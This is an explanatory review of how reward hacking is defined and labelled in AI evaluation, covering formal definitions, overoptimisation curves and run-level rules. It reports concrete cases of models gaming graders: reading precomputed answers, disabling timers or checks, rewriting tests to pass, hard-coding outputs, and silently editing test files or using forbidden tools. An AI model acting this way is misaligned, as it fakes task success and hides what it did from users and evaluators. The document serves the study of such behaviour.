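# Operational definitions of reward hacking in AI evaluation

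## What is reward hacking, and what must a usable definition specify?

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for. People who train and test AI systems can seldom measure what they want directly, so they measure something close to it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the usual examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence at a task, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code. Any of these measures can improve without an improvement in what it stands for.

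For example, Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, placed a simulated cleaning robot in a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one load at a time. It can also cover the dirt with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. This count is the proxy reward, which is the number that someone actually computes and then optimises or reports. The true reward is how well the robot did the intended job, which Osei measured by counting the loads that reached the bin.

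Osei hand-wrote two policies (a policy is a system's rule for choosing actions) and ran each for 40 steps on 20 random layouts. The "exploiter", which covers whatever dirt it stands on, averaged 24.0 on the proxy, the highest possible score, and 0.0 on the true reward. The honest policy, which always takes dirt to the bin, averaged 23.9 on the proxy and 3.6 on the true reward. The two policies would look about equal to anyone who had only the sensor's count.

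Of the 24 cells that can count as clean, 20 already do before the robot moves, so the exploiter raised the proxy by 4.0 and the honest policy by 3.9. With both measures now in units of dirt, the proxy gap (proxy score minus true performance) is 4.0 for the exploiter and about 0.3 for the honest policy. The honest policy never covers anything, so its gap must come from dirt the robot had picked up but not yet delivered when time ran out. A rule that called every positive gap a hack would therefore flag some honest runs too.

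Osei also trained a small neural network on one fixed layout, using the sensor's count and some guidance towards the dirt. The network covered dirt twice and delivered none, finishing with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues imagined a similar case, retold in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), in which a cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any mess and closes its cameras.

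The same terms apply to language models and coding agents. A language model's policy is its distribution over responses. A run is one attempt at one task, including every action the agent took. A grader, usually a program and sometimes another model, assigns the run a score. On coding tasks the grader typically executes tests, and it matters a good deal which tests the agent can access. Visible tests are those the agent can see and work against. Evaluators hide held-out tests from the agent and use them only to judge the result.

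An exploit is an action that raises the proxy score without corresponding progress on the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. The model's code searched the grader's running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also switched off the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so the routine appeared to take almost no time.

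Held-out tests catch many of the cruder exploits. For *X-Coder* (2026), a project that trains models on synthetic programming problems, researchers read 700 runs by hand and found a hacking pattern in 60, mostly programs with memorised sample answers written into them. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed every held-out test. The other also contained a correct general algorithm, and its memorised answers had no effect.

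### Exploiting a reward in training, gaming a task in use

METR notes in a footnote that "reward hacking" is not literally accurate here, because its tests gave o3 no reward for a high score. METR interprets the cheating as behavior that the model learned in training, where it was rewarded, and repeated on tasks that resembled the training ones.

The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* divides the term in two for this reason. It uses "misspecified-reward exploitation" for cases where the reward function rewards behaviour the developers don't want, and training strengthens that behaviour. The reward function is the proxy, and the developer's intention goes unmet. "Task gaming" means cheating or taking a shortcut on a task given in the model's instructions. Here the proxy is a metric the model knows about, such as a set of test cases, and the unmet intention is the user's.

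The two often coincide, as when a coding model learns in training to overwrite tests and then does so for a customer, but each can occur alone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a flawed reward that taught a model a verbal habit, though the habit did not help it fake success on any task it was given. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it later audited, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to get higher rewards than answers to the same problem without them. The habit spread to conversations where the personality was switched off.

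The evidence in the other direction comes from experiments that raised task gaming without rewarding it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that discussed an AI's tendency to reward hack but did not demonstrate it. In the largest model, the share of responses labelled as hacks rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. The result is preliminary. One mid-sized model showed no increase, and many labelling criteria were loose enough that a harmless answer could meet them.

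ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout ran a tighter test in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They collected solutions from a model under a prompt that encouraged hacking, discarded every hack, and trained on the rest with the encouraging prompt removed. Every training example therefore had an honest outcome, but GPT-4o still hacked more after training. Hacking fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, but in every model it ended higher than after ordinary training on honest solutions. The experiment used only 146 training examples, so it shows that training on honest outcomes can increase hacking but gives little evidence of how common this is.

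People also use the term without distinguishing between motives. TurnTrout points out that the 2016 definition already covered both an AI that finds unintended ways to a high score and an AI that pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting its reward function. Almost all the reward hacking people observe in practice is of the first kind. In an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude towards rewriting its reward function, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

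Misspecified-reward exploitation depends on both the model and the reward function that trained it, and an outside evaluator testing a finished model rarely has access to that reward function. The evaluator can therefore establish task gaming from a transcript, but not where it came from.

### Cheating as damage to a measurement

Evaluators have a narrower concern: whether their scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Hamin and Edelman base their definition on this concern in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the task is implemented, solving it in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement".

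Only the evaluator's intention counts here. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, explains that the model need not have broken a written rule, and that the evaluator need not decide whether the model understood that the solution was unwelcome. A score raised by a loophole no longer predicts how the model will do outside the test, and it makes comparisons unfair to models that kept to the spirit of the instructions.

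CAISI, which found cheating in its own evaluation logs, sorts it into two classes. Solution contamination means the agent reached information that it was not supposed to have and would not have in the realistic setting. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software that have already been fixed, o3 downloaded a newer version of the library to see the fix. Grader gaming means the agent satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the task. This is possible because the evaluator wants the issue fixed, but the grader checks only that the tests pass. OpenAI's o4-mini was given a bug that made an internal check fail under certain conditions, and it commented out the check.

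The two classes require different evidence. A repair copied from a later version of the library may be good code, and it would pass any held-out test of whether the bug is gone. It is invalid only as a measure of whether the model can fix bugs, and detecting that requires examining how the agent produced the repair. The disabled check is bad code, which a better test could expose.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that aims at a goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. This definition includes failed attempts, whereas CAISI's wording requires the model to have solved the task, since a failed attempt leaves the measurement intact. The two definitions can therefore give different rates for the same set of transcripts, even when both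 are applied correctly.

### The four parts of an operational definition

Two people could agree on either of these definitions of cheating and still label the same run differently. An operational definition must be a procedure that specifies a proxy, a measure of the truth, a rule with a threshold for comparing them, and the unit to which the label applies.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) specifies all four in a few lines. The model gets an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can write to both its solution file and the file that tests it. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True" without an error, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is correct. A run is a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Both measures take only two values, so the threshold is already set and no one has to interpret the result.

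*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as the existence of some situation and action for which the proxy reward is much greater than the true reward. This definition cannot classify any case until someone sets a numerical threshold for "much greater". The two rewards must also be on a common scale. In Osei's gridworld, subtracting true reward from the raw sensor count gives 24.0 for the exploiter and 20.3 for the honest policy, which makes the honest policy look nearly as bad. Excluding the 20 cells that were clean at the start reduces the gaps to 4.0 and 0.3.

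The unit is the part of a definition that writers most often leave out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) offers a rule for a training process, which flags reward hacking when the proxy score rises from one step to the next while independently assessed performance falls. This is a useful alarm, but the paper says it is not an exhaustive definition, since an exploit may be present from the start or may leave quality unchanged. The rule would miss Osei's trained robot, for example, because its true reward stayed near zero throughout training and so could not fall.

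*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines hacking separately for models and for individual responses. A "hacking model" is one that trained with access to a loophole and earned more reward than a model trained on the same task without the loophole. A "hacking sample" is a single response that earns the proxy reward only while the loophole is open. A model's label does not determine the label of each response, so counts of hacking models and hacking samples are not interchangeable. The formal literature uses the word more broadly. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, "hackable" there describes a pair of reward functions, and a pair can be hackable without any particular policy performing badly.

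### Why the true reward is an estimate

The truth measure is the hardest of the four parts to get right. If developers could compute the true reward exactly and easily, they would usually train and test on it instead of a proxy. *Countdown-Code* and the gridworld avoid this problem because their designers chose tasks where a few lines of code can check success. Elsewhere, "true reward" in practice means a second measure that is better protected than the proxy.

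Second measures also contain errors. In *X-Coder*, the tests used for training had a labelling error of 5.27% per test. Suppose a held-out suite of ten tests had the same error rate, the errors were independent, and a program had to pass all ten. A correct program would then fail about 42% of the time, and a comparison rule like that of *Countdown-Code* would record many of those failures as hacks if the program had passed the visible tests. Scoring by the share of tests passed reduces this effect but again requires a threshold.

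A usable definition must also account for what the user wanted. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the user's intention as the true reward and the written prompt as a lossy proxy for it, because the prompt omits much of what the user assumed or had already rejected. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, encountered this problem in a chess test. The prompt said the test measured "your ability" to play, and OpenAI's model Astra could access a strong chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a short file that defined the model's own ability as what it could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. With this file, Astra did not use the program in any of five runs and lost all five.

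Five runs is a small sample, and the model's silence about the chess program in the first 20 runs looks suspicious. Still, Hoang's objection has some force, because a model trained to use tools could take "your ability" to include them. Under CAISI's definition, the first 20 runs are cheating either way, since the evaluator meant to measure unaided play. Under a definition based on the task's stated scope and rules, whether they are cheating depends on how one reads "your ability" in the prompt.

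## How do formal definitions compare proxy and true reward?

Formal definitions of reward hacking mostly compare whole policies, and labelling a single run requires other rules. P(π) is the average proxy reward that a policy π earns over many runs, and T(π) is its average true reward. Three definitions use these averages, and they differ mainly in whether they compare a policy with any other policy, a fixed base policy (a reference behaviour, such as the model before training), or the same policy one optimisation step earlier.

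### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

A reversal occurs when switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Osei's gridworld meets this condition, since moving from the honest policy to the exploiter raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 3.6. If one reward changes and the other stays the same, there is no reversal. If the set of policies contains no reversal, the pair of rewards is unhackable, meaning that no switch within the set raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

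Whether a proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair depends on which policies are in the set. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can clean any combination of rooms, there are eight policies, and none scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A policy with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the two counted rooms, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel that gain in true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

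The proxy that gives reward for two rooms also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic and does nothing else, while another cleans only the kitchen. The coin-tossing policy averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. The kitchen policy scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks it below the coin-tossing policy even though its true reward is higher.

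Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every pair of rewards is hackable when policies can be random. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that give each action a probability depending only on the current state. Over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable if and only if at least one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A reward is trivial if every policy earns the same amount of it. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order.

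Writers often leave out equivalent pairs of reward functions when they quote this result. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, for example, gives the condition as "one of the two reward functions is constant". The original paper's abstract also omits equivalent pairs, but its theorem includes them.

The result follows from the fact that average reward is linear in a policy's visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. If p(s, a) and t(s, a) are the proxy and true rewards for taking that action in that state, then

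P(π) = Σ p(s, a) · F(s, a) and T(π) = Σ t(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sums run over all states and actions.

A policy's visit counts can serve as the coordinates of a point. If the policy gives every action some probability, small changes to those probabilities can move the point in any direction the environment allows. Each reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a flat boundary through the point separates the directions that raise the reward from those that lower it. If the boundaries for the proxy and the true reward differ even slightly, there is a wedge between them where the proxy rises and the true reward falls, and a small step into it produces a reversal.

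An unhackable pair must therefore have a single shared boundary. If both rewards rise on the same side of it, they are equivalent, and they rank all policies the same way, not just nearby ones, because the weights are the same everywhere. If they rise on opposite sides, any change that improves one worsens the other, so the pair is hackable. The argument does not apply to a trivial reward, which has no boundary because no change of policy affects it.

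Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when the set is narrowed to near-optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones, because policies in either set can still be varied slightly in every direction. For a finite set, such as the eight cleaning policies, they show that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies do not all have the same visit counts.

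Under the theorem, almost every realistic proxy is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that an evaluator therefore learns little from the label about the policy that training produces. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because a reversal may involve a policy that training would never find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, however much true reward that would earn. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand and found that optimising them led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

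A hackable proxy can even work better than the true reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient training, which shifts a model's probability towards outputs that score above its current average. If a mediocre output starts out more likely than the best one, it can gain probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output a low score can avoid this stall, so the true reward rises faster than it would if the model were trained on the true reward itself. The proof assumes a simple model with a single prompt and exact gradients, but it shows that disagreement between two rewards is not enough to determine whether optimising one will damage the other.

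### Doing worse than a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking by the policy that optimisation produces. In a short talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw set out the two questions that motivated this definition: what makes a reward a reasonable proxy, and how badly must a policy do before its behaviour counts as hacking? Optimising the exact negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but nobody would have considered that negative a proxy. A policy that falls slightly short of the best possible result has not necessarily hacked the reward.

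A base policy provides an answer to both questions. The definition has two conditions:

1. The proxy reward p(s, a) and the true reward t(s, a) have a correlation r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
2. A policy π optimised for the proxy has T(π) < T(base).

Laidlaw and colleagues also use the word "hackable", but they mean that a policy with the highest possible proxy reward does worse than the base. A proxy can therefore be hackable in Skalse's sense but not in theirs.

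Their main example is a simulated highway on which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The base policy follows a standard model of human driving. In that model, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so the proxy looks sensible. Autonomous cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the on-ramp. Traffic already on the highway moved freely and kept the average speed high, while drivers on the ramp could not get on. The true reward was about −2,280 for the base policy and −57,380 for the policy trained on average speed. Training directly on commute time gave −930.

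The same pattern appeared in four other settings. In an insulin treatment simulation, a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin lowered the true reward from −72,600 to −599,000. In a chatbot experiment, where a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The other two settings were a pandemic simulator and a small gridworld about watering tomatoes. The traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks came from an earlier collection of reward hacking examples, so the results show that the definition covers accepted cases but are a weak test of whether it would wrongly include others.

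A correlation under the base policy guarantees little about policies that behave differently. To see why, rescale both rewards so that under the base policy each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, and the remainder averages zero as long as the policy acts like the base. An optimised policy can visit mostly those states where the remainder is large. Laidlaw and colleagues limit this effect with the chi-squared divergence D, which measures how far the visits of the two policies differ and is zero when they match. In the rescaled units, they prove that

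gain in T ≥ (gain in P − √((1 − r²) · D)) / r.

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations if D = 4. If D = 9, the bound falls to −0.375, so the true reward could have fallen despite the same proxy gain. This is also why the researchers recommend penalising divergence during training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* extends the idea by training a policy against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

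### Falling true reward during optimisation

The third definition is the rule for training processes from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. In symbols, it flags the step from π(t) to π(t+1) when

P(π(t+1)) > P(π(t)) and T(π(t+1)) < T(π(t)).

This definition is Skalse's reversal, restricted to two consecutive policies that the optimisation actually produced. It requires no base policy, but it does require measuring the true reward repeatedly during optimisation.

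The rule matches a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured on models from the GPT-3 series in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the "gold" model, as the source of true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels.

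Gao and colleagues then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. They call this overoptimisation.

They described the curves with simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the initial and the optimised policy, another measure of how far the two differ. If the initial policy has a gold score of zero, the gold score after optimisation is approximately

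- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on such things as the size of the proxy model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n formula also shows how much two definitions of hacking can differ. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the trajectory rule flags every step after that. The score returns to its starting value at twice that distance, d = α/β, so comparing scores with the initial policy's reveals no hacking until then. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 and the return to the starting value is at d = 4. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which puts the peak at about 150 samples and the return at about 24 million.

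A proxy can increasingly overstate the true reward without the true reward ever peaking and declining. Gao and colleagues work through the case where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the true reward and the noise have the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. The gap between them widens, but the true reward keeps rising. The decline in true reward that the researchers observed must have come from some other kind of error, or from noise that breaks these assumptions.

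One weakness of the 2022 experiment is that it used a reward model as the true reward, but later studies found similar behaviour with other measures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from preference data without a separate reward model. The formula fitted well when GPT-4's verdicts served as the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. Under best-of-n sampling with several different reward models, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, a decline that errors in a gold model cannot explain.

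*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for the sampling methods it studies, the expected true reward has at most one peak, which it calls the hacking threshold. Finding the threshold requires a sample of responses with true scores, because the proxy score rises both before and after it.

Optimizing some proxies lowers the true reward from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with five possible outputs, in which the base policy has a true reward of about 0.31. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, and best-of-n sampling against it raises the true reward to about 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. Another proxy overrates a worthless output that the base policy already produces half the time, and sampling against this proxy lowers the true reward immediately.

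The trajectory rule catches both declines, but it would miss a case that the same paper reports from a production system. An automatic process rewrote a model's prompt in vocabulary that a judge model favoured. The share of answers passing one of the judge's checks rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The paper treats this as exploitation, although no step lowered the true reward.

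### Four policies under the three definitions

Suppose a developer starts from a base policy and saves three checkpoints during training, A, B and C. The proxy and true rewards both run from 0 to 1, and the numbers are made up.

| Policy | Proxy | True | Reversal with an earlier policy? | Worse than base? | True reward fell as proxy rose in the last step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – | – |
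| A | 0.70 | 0.65 | No | No | No |
| B | 0.90 | 0.55 | Yes, with A | No | Yes |
| C | 0.95 | 0.30 | Yes, with base, A and B | Yes | Yes |

Under all the definitions, A is an improvement and C is a hack. The definitions differ on the move from A to B, which raises the proxy by 0.20 and lowers the true reward by 0.10. That move is a reversal in Skalse's sense and a flagged step under the trajectory rule. It is not a hack under Laidlaw's definition, because B's true reward is still 0.05 above the base's. The comparison with the base is useful to a developer deciding whether training was worthwhile, but one deciding when to stop would want to know that A was better.

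The "worse than base" column assumes that Laidlaw's correlation condition holds. The table cannot establish this, because the condition concerns individual states and actions under the base policy and the table contains only averages for whole policies. Proxy and true reward are negatively correlated across the four rows (about −0.44), but this does not contradict the assumption, since three of the rows describe policies that have moved away from the base.

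Much of the disagreement about B comes from which policies are compared. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, apply Skalse's definition to a set of two policies, the optimised one and a reference. The proxy and true reward are unhackable when the set contains only the base and B, but hackable when it contains only the base and C. These results match those from Laidlaw's definition here.

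Whether a policy counts as a hack depends just as much on the base policy. If the base had scored 0.20 on the true reward instead of 0.50, even C would no longer count as a hack under Laidlaw's definition, although its behaviour would be the same. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes the general point that the reference policy is a free parameter, so scoring above or below it doesn't necessarily show whether a policy is good or harmful.

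A policy can beat the base policy and still fall far short of the true reward it could have earned. In Laidlaw's pandemic simulation, the base policy scored −12.26 and a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65. A policy that exploited the proxy and scored −10 would still pass, because it beat the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that once their method for repairing a proxy settles on a policy, that policy does at least as well as the reference. This guarantee is weak when the reference policy is randomly initialised, as it was in some of their experiments.

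A single baseline also doesn't measure how harmful a policy is. A policy with a true reward of 0.49 would get the same label as C at 0.30. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* instead uses two reference values: the value if nobody deploys the agent, and the much lower value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. It grades an agent by how far its performance drops from the higher value towards the lower.

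The trajectory rule's result depends on which checkpoints were saved and where training began. If the developer had saved only the base and B, both rewards would appear to have risen and the rule would flag nothing. If another team started training from C and reached a proxy reward of 0.97 and a true reward of 0.31, both would have risen, so the rule would flag no hacking even if the model had used the same exploit from the start.

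Measurement error is a problem for all three definitions because evaluators can only estimate T. A fall of 0.10 between A and B might be due to chance if each figure comes from a few dozen runs. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals in which the true rewards differ by less than some tolerance. A tolerance of 0.15 would remove the reversal between A and B but keep those between C and each of the other policies.

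### A proxy that is wrong by a constant

A proxy can be wrong about the reward of every policy and still identify the best one. Suppose that for the same four policies the proxy always equals the true reward plus 0.30. The base then scores 0.80 on the proxy, A scores 0.95, B scores 0.85 and C scores 0.60. The proxy ranks the policies in the same order as the true reward, so choosing the policy with the highest proxy score still selects A.

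This is not hacking under any of the three definitions. The two rewards are equivalent, so the pair is unhackable. Their correlation under the base policy is 1 (provided the true reward varies at all), and a policy that is best on the proxy is also best on the true reward, so it cannot do worse than the base policy. Along any trajectory, the two rewards rise and fall together. Adding a constant to the reward is as safe as rescaling it, although Laidlaw and colleagues summarise Skalse's theorem as requiring the proxy to match the true reward "up to scaling".

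Definitions based on the size of the error give a different result in this case. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, which counts any large excess of proxy over true reward as hacking, also measures misalignment by the average absolute difference between the two. That average is 0.30 for all four policies, including the unoptimised base policy. If the proxy exceeded the true reward by a large enough constant, every action would count as a hack. The signed proxy gap has the same weakness when used without a baseline. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by shifting each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero.

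But the constant must be the same for every run. In Skalse's setting, adding a fixed amount to the reward at each step is harmless, because the discounted visit counts of every policy add up to the same total. But in many practical tasks, the agent decides when to finish. If the proxy in such a task adds an extra 0.1 per step, a run of 10 steps gains 1 point and a run of 50 steps gains 5, so an agent can raise its score by taking longer.

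## When does a single run count as a hack?

Definitions based on average rewards apply to policies, but an evaluator reading logs has to label individual runs. Under outcome-based definitions, a run is a hack if its proxy score was high and its true performance was low. Under act-based definitions, a run is a hack if the agent did something like edit a test, regardless of its scores. Many runs get the same label either way, but enough differ to change hack rates and even model rankings.

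### Labels based on two scores

*Countdown-Code* uses the simplest outcome-based rule, which counts a run as a hack if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. One of its puzzles is to write an expression that equals 57 using the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A 7-billion-parameter model left the expression empty and rewrote the test so that it always returned "True". A 3-billion-parameter model could only reach 175, so it changed the target to 175. Both runs earned the proxy reward but scored 0 on the true reward, which checks the expression against the original numbers and target.

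An honest mistake cannot trigger this rule. The original test checks the arithmetic correctly, so a wrong expression fails unless the model has altered one of the two files. Comparing the files before and after a run would therefore catch every hack. It would also flag a model that rewrote the test and then supplied a correct expression, which can't be detected from the scores alone.

Ordinary programming tests check only some inputs, so honest mistakes can pass them. In another example from *Countdown-Code*, a model had to add up time intervals. Its code handled overlapping intervals wrongly, but none of the three visible tests contained an overlap. The binary rule would label this run a hack if correctness meant passing every hidden test, but the researchers classed it as an ordinary error.

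Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, leave room for such errors by setting a threshold on each score. They trained models on competitive programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three known loopholes, one of which accepted an object that claims to equal anything it is compared with. The true reward, which they call the gold reward, was the share passed in the complete test program. A response is a hack if its proxy reward is at or above one threshold and its gold reward is at or below another. In practice, they sorted responses into four classes:

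- robust-honest: proxy and gold both at least 0.8
- narrow-honest: proxy at least 0.8, gold above 0.1 and below 0.8
- hack: proxy at least 0.8, gold below 0.1
- ordinary failure: proxy below 0.8

Code with a bug like the overlapping-intervals one counts as narrow-honest rather than as a hack, as long as it passes enough of the complete tests. But the "honest" label depends only on a pair of scores, so a program that solved the easy cases properly and returned stored answers for the rest could also receive it. During training, narrow-honest responses became more common as fully correct ones declined, shortly before hacking became dominant, so it would be risky to assume that all of them were honest attempts.

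*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a stricter rule in one of its two environments built from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. The model is told to write "the most minimalist" code that passes the examples shown. It earns the full reward if its code passes either those examples or the complete test suite, which typically has dozens of assertions (individual checks). A response is a hack if and only if it passes every example and none of the held-out assertions. Code that passes the examples and some of the held-out assertions is labeled "other".

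A looser rule would have counted many ordinary bugs as hacks. Deng and colleagues found that among responses that passed only the examples, wrong algorithms were fairly common and clear hard-coding (writing the expected answers into the program) was much rarer. They were mainly interested in the training step at which at least half of a model's responses are hacks, and a rule that included ordinary bugs would have put that step too early.

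The strict rule can also miss obvious hacks. One HumanEval problem in *Countdown-Code* asks for the largest number smaller than n that divides n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. A model submitted a program that always returned 1, with a comment that it was overriding the implementation to pass the test. Because 1 is the correct answer for every prime number, a single prime other than 3 and 7 among the held-out tests would change this response's label from "hack" to "other" under the strict rule.

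### Labels based on the agent's actions

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, chose an act-based definition for a study of nine programming problems with faulty checkers. Several of the problems had more than one valid answer, but their checkers accepted only one. Eight models tried each problem five times in each of four conditions, for 360 runs per condition: no intervention, a tool for reporting defects to a human (the escalation channel), a written policy against reward hacking, and both the tool and the policy.

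A run counts as a hack if the agent hard-codes an answer or modifies either of two test files, even if the submitted solution is correct. A judge model, GPT-4o, checks the final code for signs of hard-coding. A separate check compares a digital fingerprint of each test file at the start and end of the run. Reading the test files without changing them does not count as a hack. Using a heuristic, meaning a method that may not work in general, does not count either, unless the judge finds signs that the agent built it around the tests.

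Gomez gives three reasons for this choice. Researchers can specify an act before the experiment, whereas an outcome-based label depends on how they later decide which solutions are correct. The policy given to some agents also forbids changing tests, regardless of the result. Finally, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), the source of the problems, had already labelled an edited test a hack even though the solution was correct, and Gomez follows it.

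The study's data support the first reason. Because the original checkers were faulty, Gomez needed new ones to decide which solutions were correct. Claude Fable 5 wrote them, and a second model, GLM-5.2, independently derived another set. Comparing the two sets exposed outdated verdicts on ten runs, and correcting them changed five to "solved". Those changes would have altered an outcome-based label but not the act-based label, which did not depend on whether the solution was correct.

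Across the four conditions, agents edited a test file in 95 runs. In 70, the submitted solution was correct. In 10, it was wrong but passed the altered test. In the other 15, either the solution was wrong and still failed, or nobody could adjudicate the run. The table removes the 70 runs with correct solutions from the hack count and leaves the hard-coded runs as they were.

| Condition | Hard-coded runs | Runs with test edits | Edits with a correct solution | Act-based hack rate | Rate without those edits |
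|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50 | 35 | 30 | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Escalation channel | 32 | 22 | 16 | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Policy | 12 | 23 | 18 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Both | 4 | 15 | 6 | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The combined intervention reduces hacking by 78% under the act-based definition and by 76% when runs with correct solutions are excluded, so the main finding holds either way. The choice of definition matters more for test edits. These fell from 35 to 15, but the whole net decline came from runs with correct solutions, which fell from 30 to 6. Edits that turned a wrong answer into a pass went from 2 to 3. These last numbers are too small to show a trend, but there is no sign that the intervention reduced the tampering an outcome-based evaluator would care about most.

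The recount also reverses the order of two models. Over all four conditions, Grok 4.5 had 26 hacks and GPT-5.3-Codex had 18. All nine of Grok's test edits came with correct solutions, so without them Grok drops to 17, just below GPT-5.3-Codex. The OpenAI models also ran without the text-editing tool that the other models had, which may have made them less likely to edit tests.

The agents' submitted answers mentioned the edit to the checker in only 3 of the 95 runs. In most cases, a user would have received a good solution and a test suite that the agent had changed without telling them. This weakens the argument that an agent with a correct solution and a faulty checker has merely repaired the checker.

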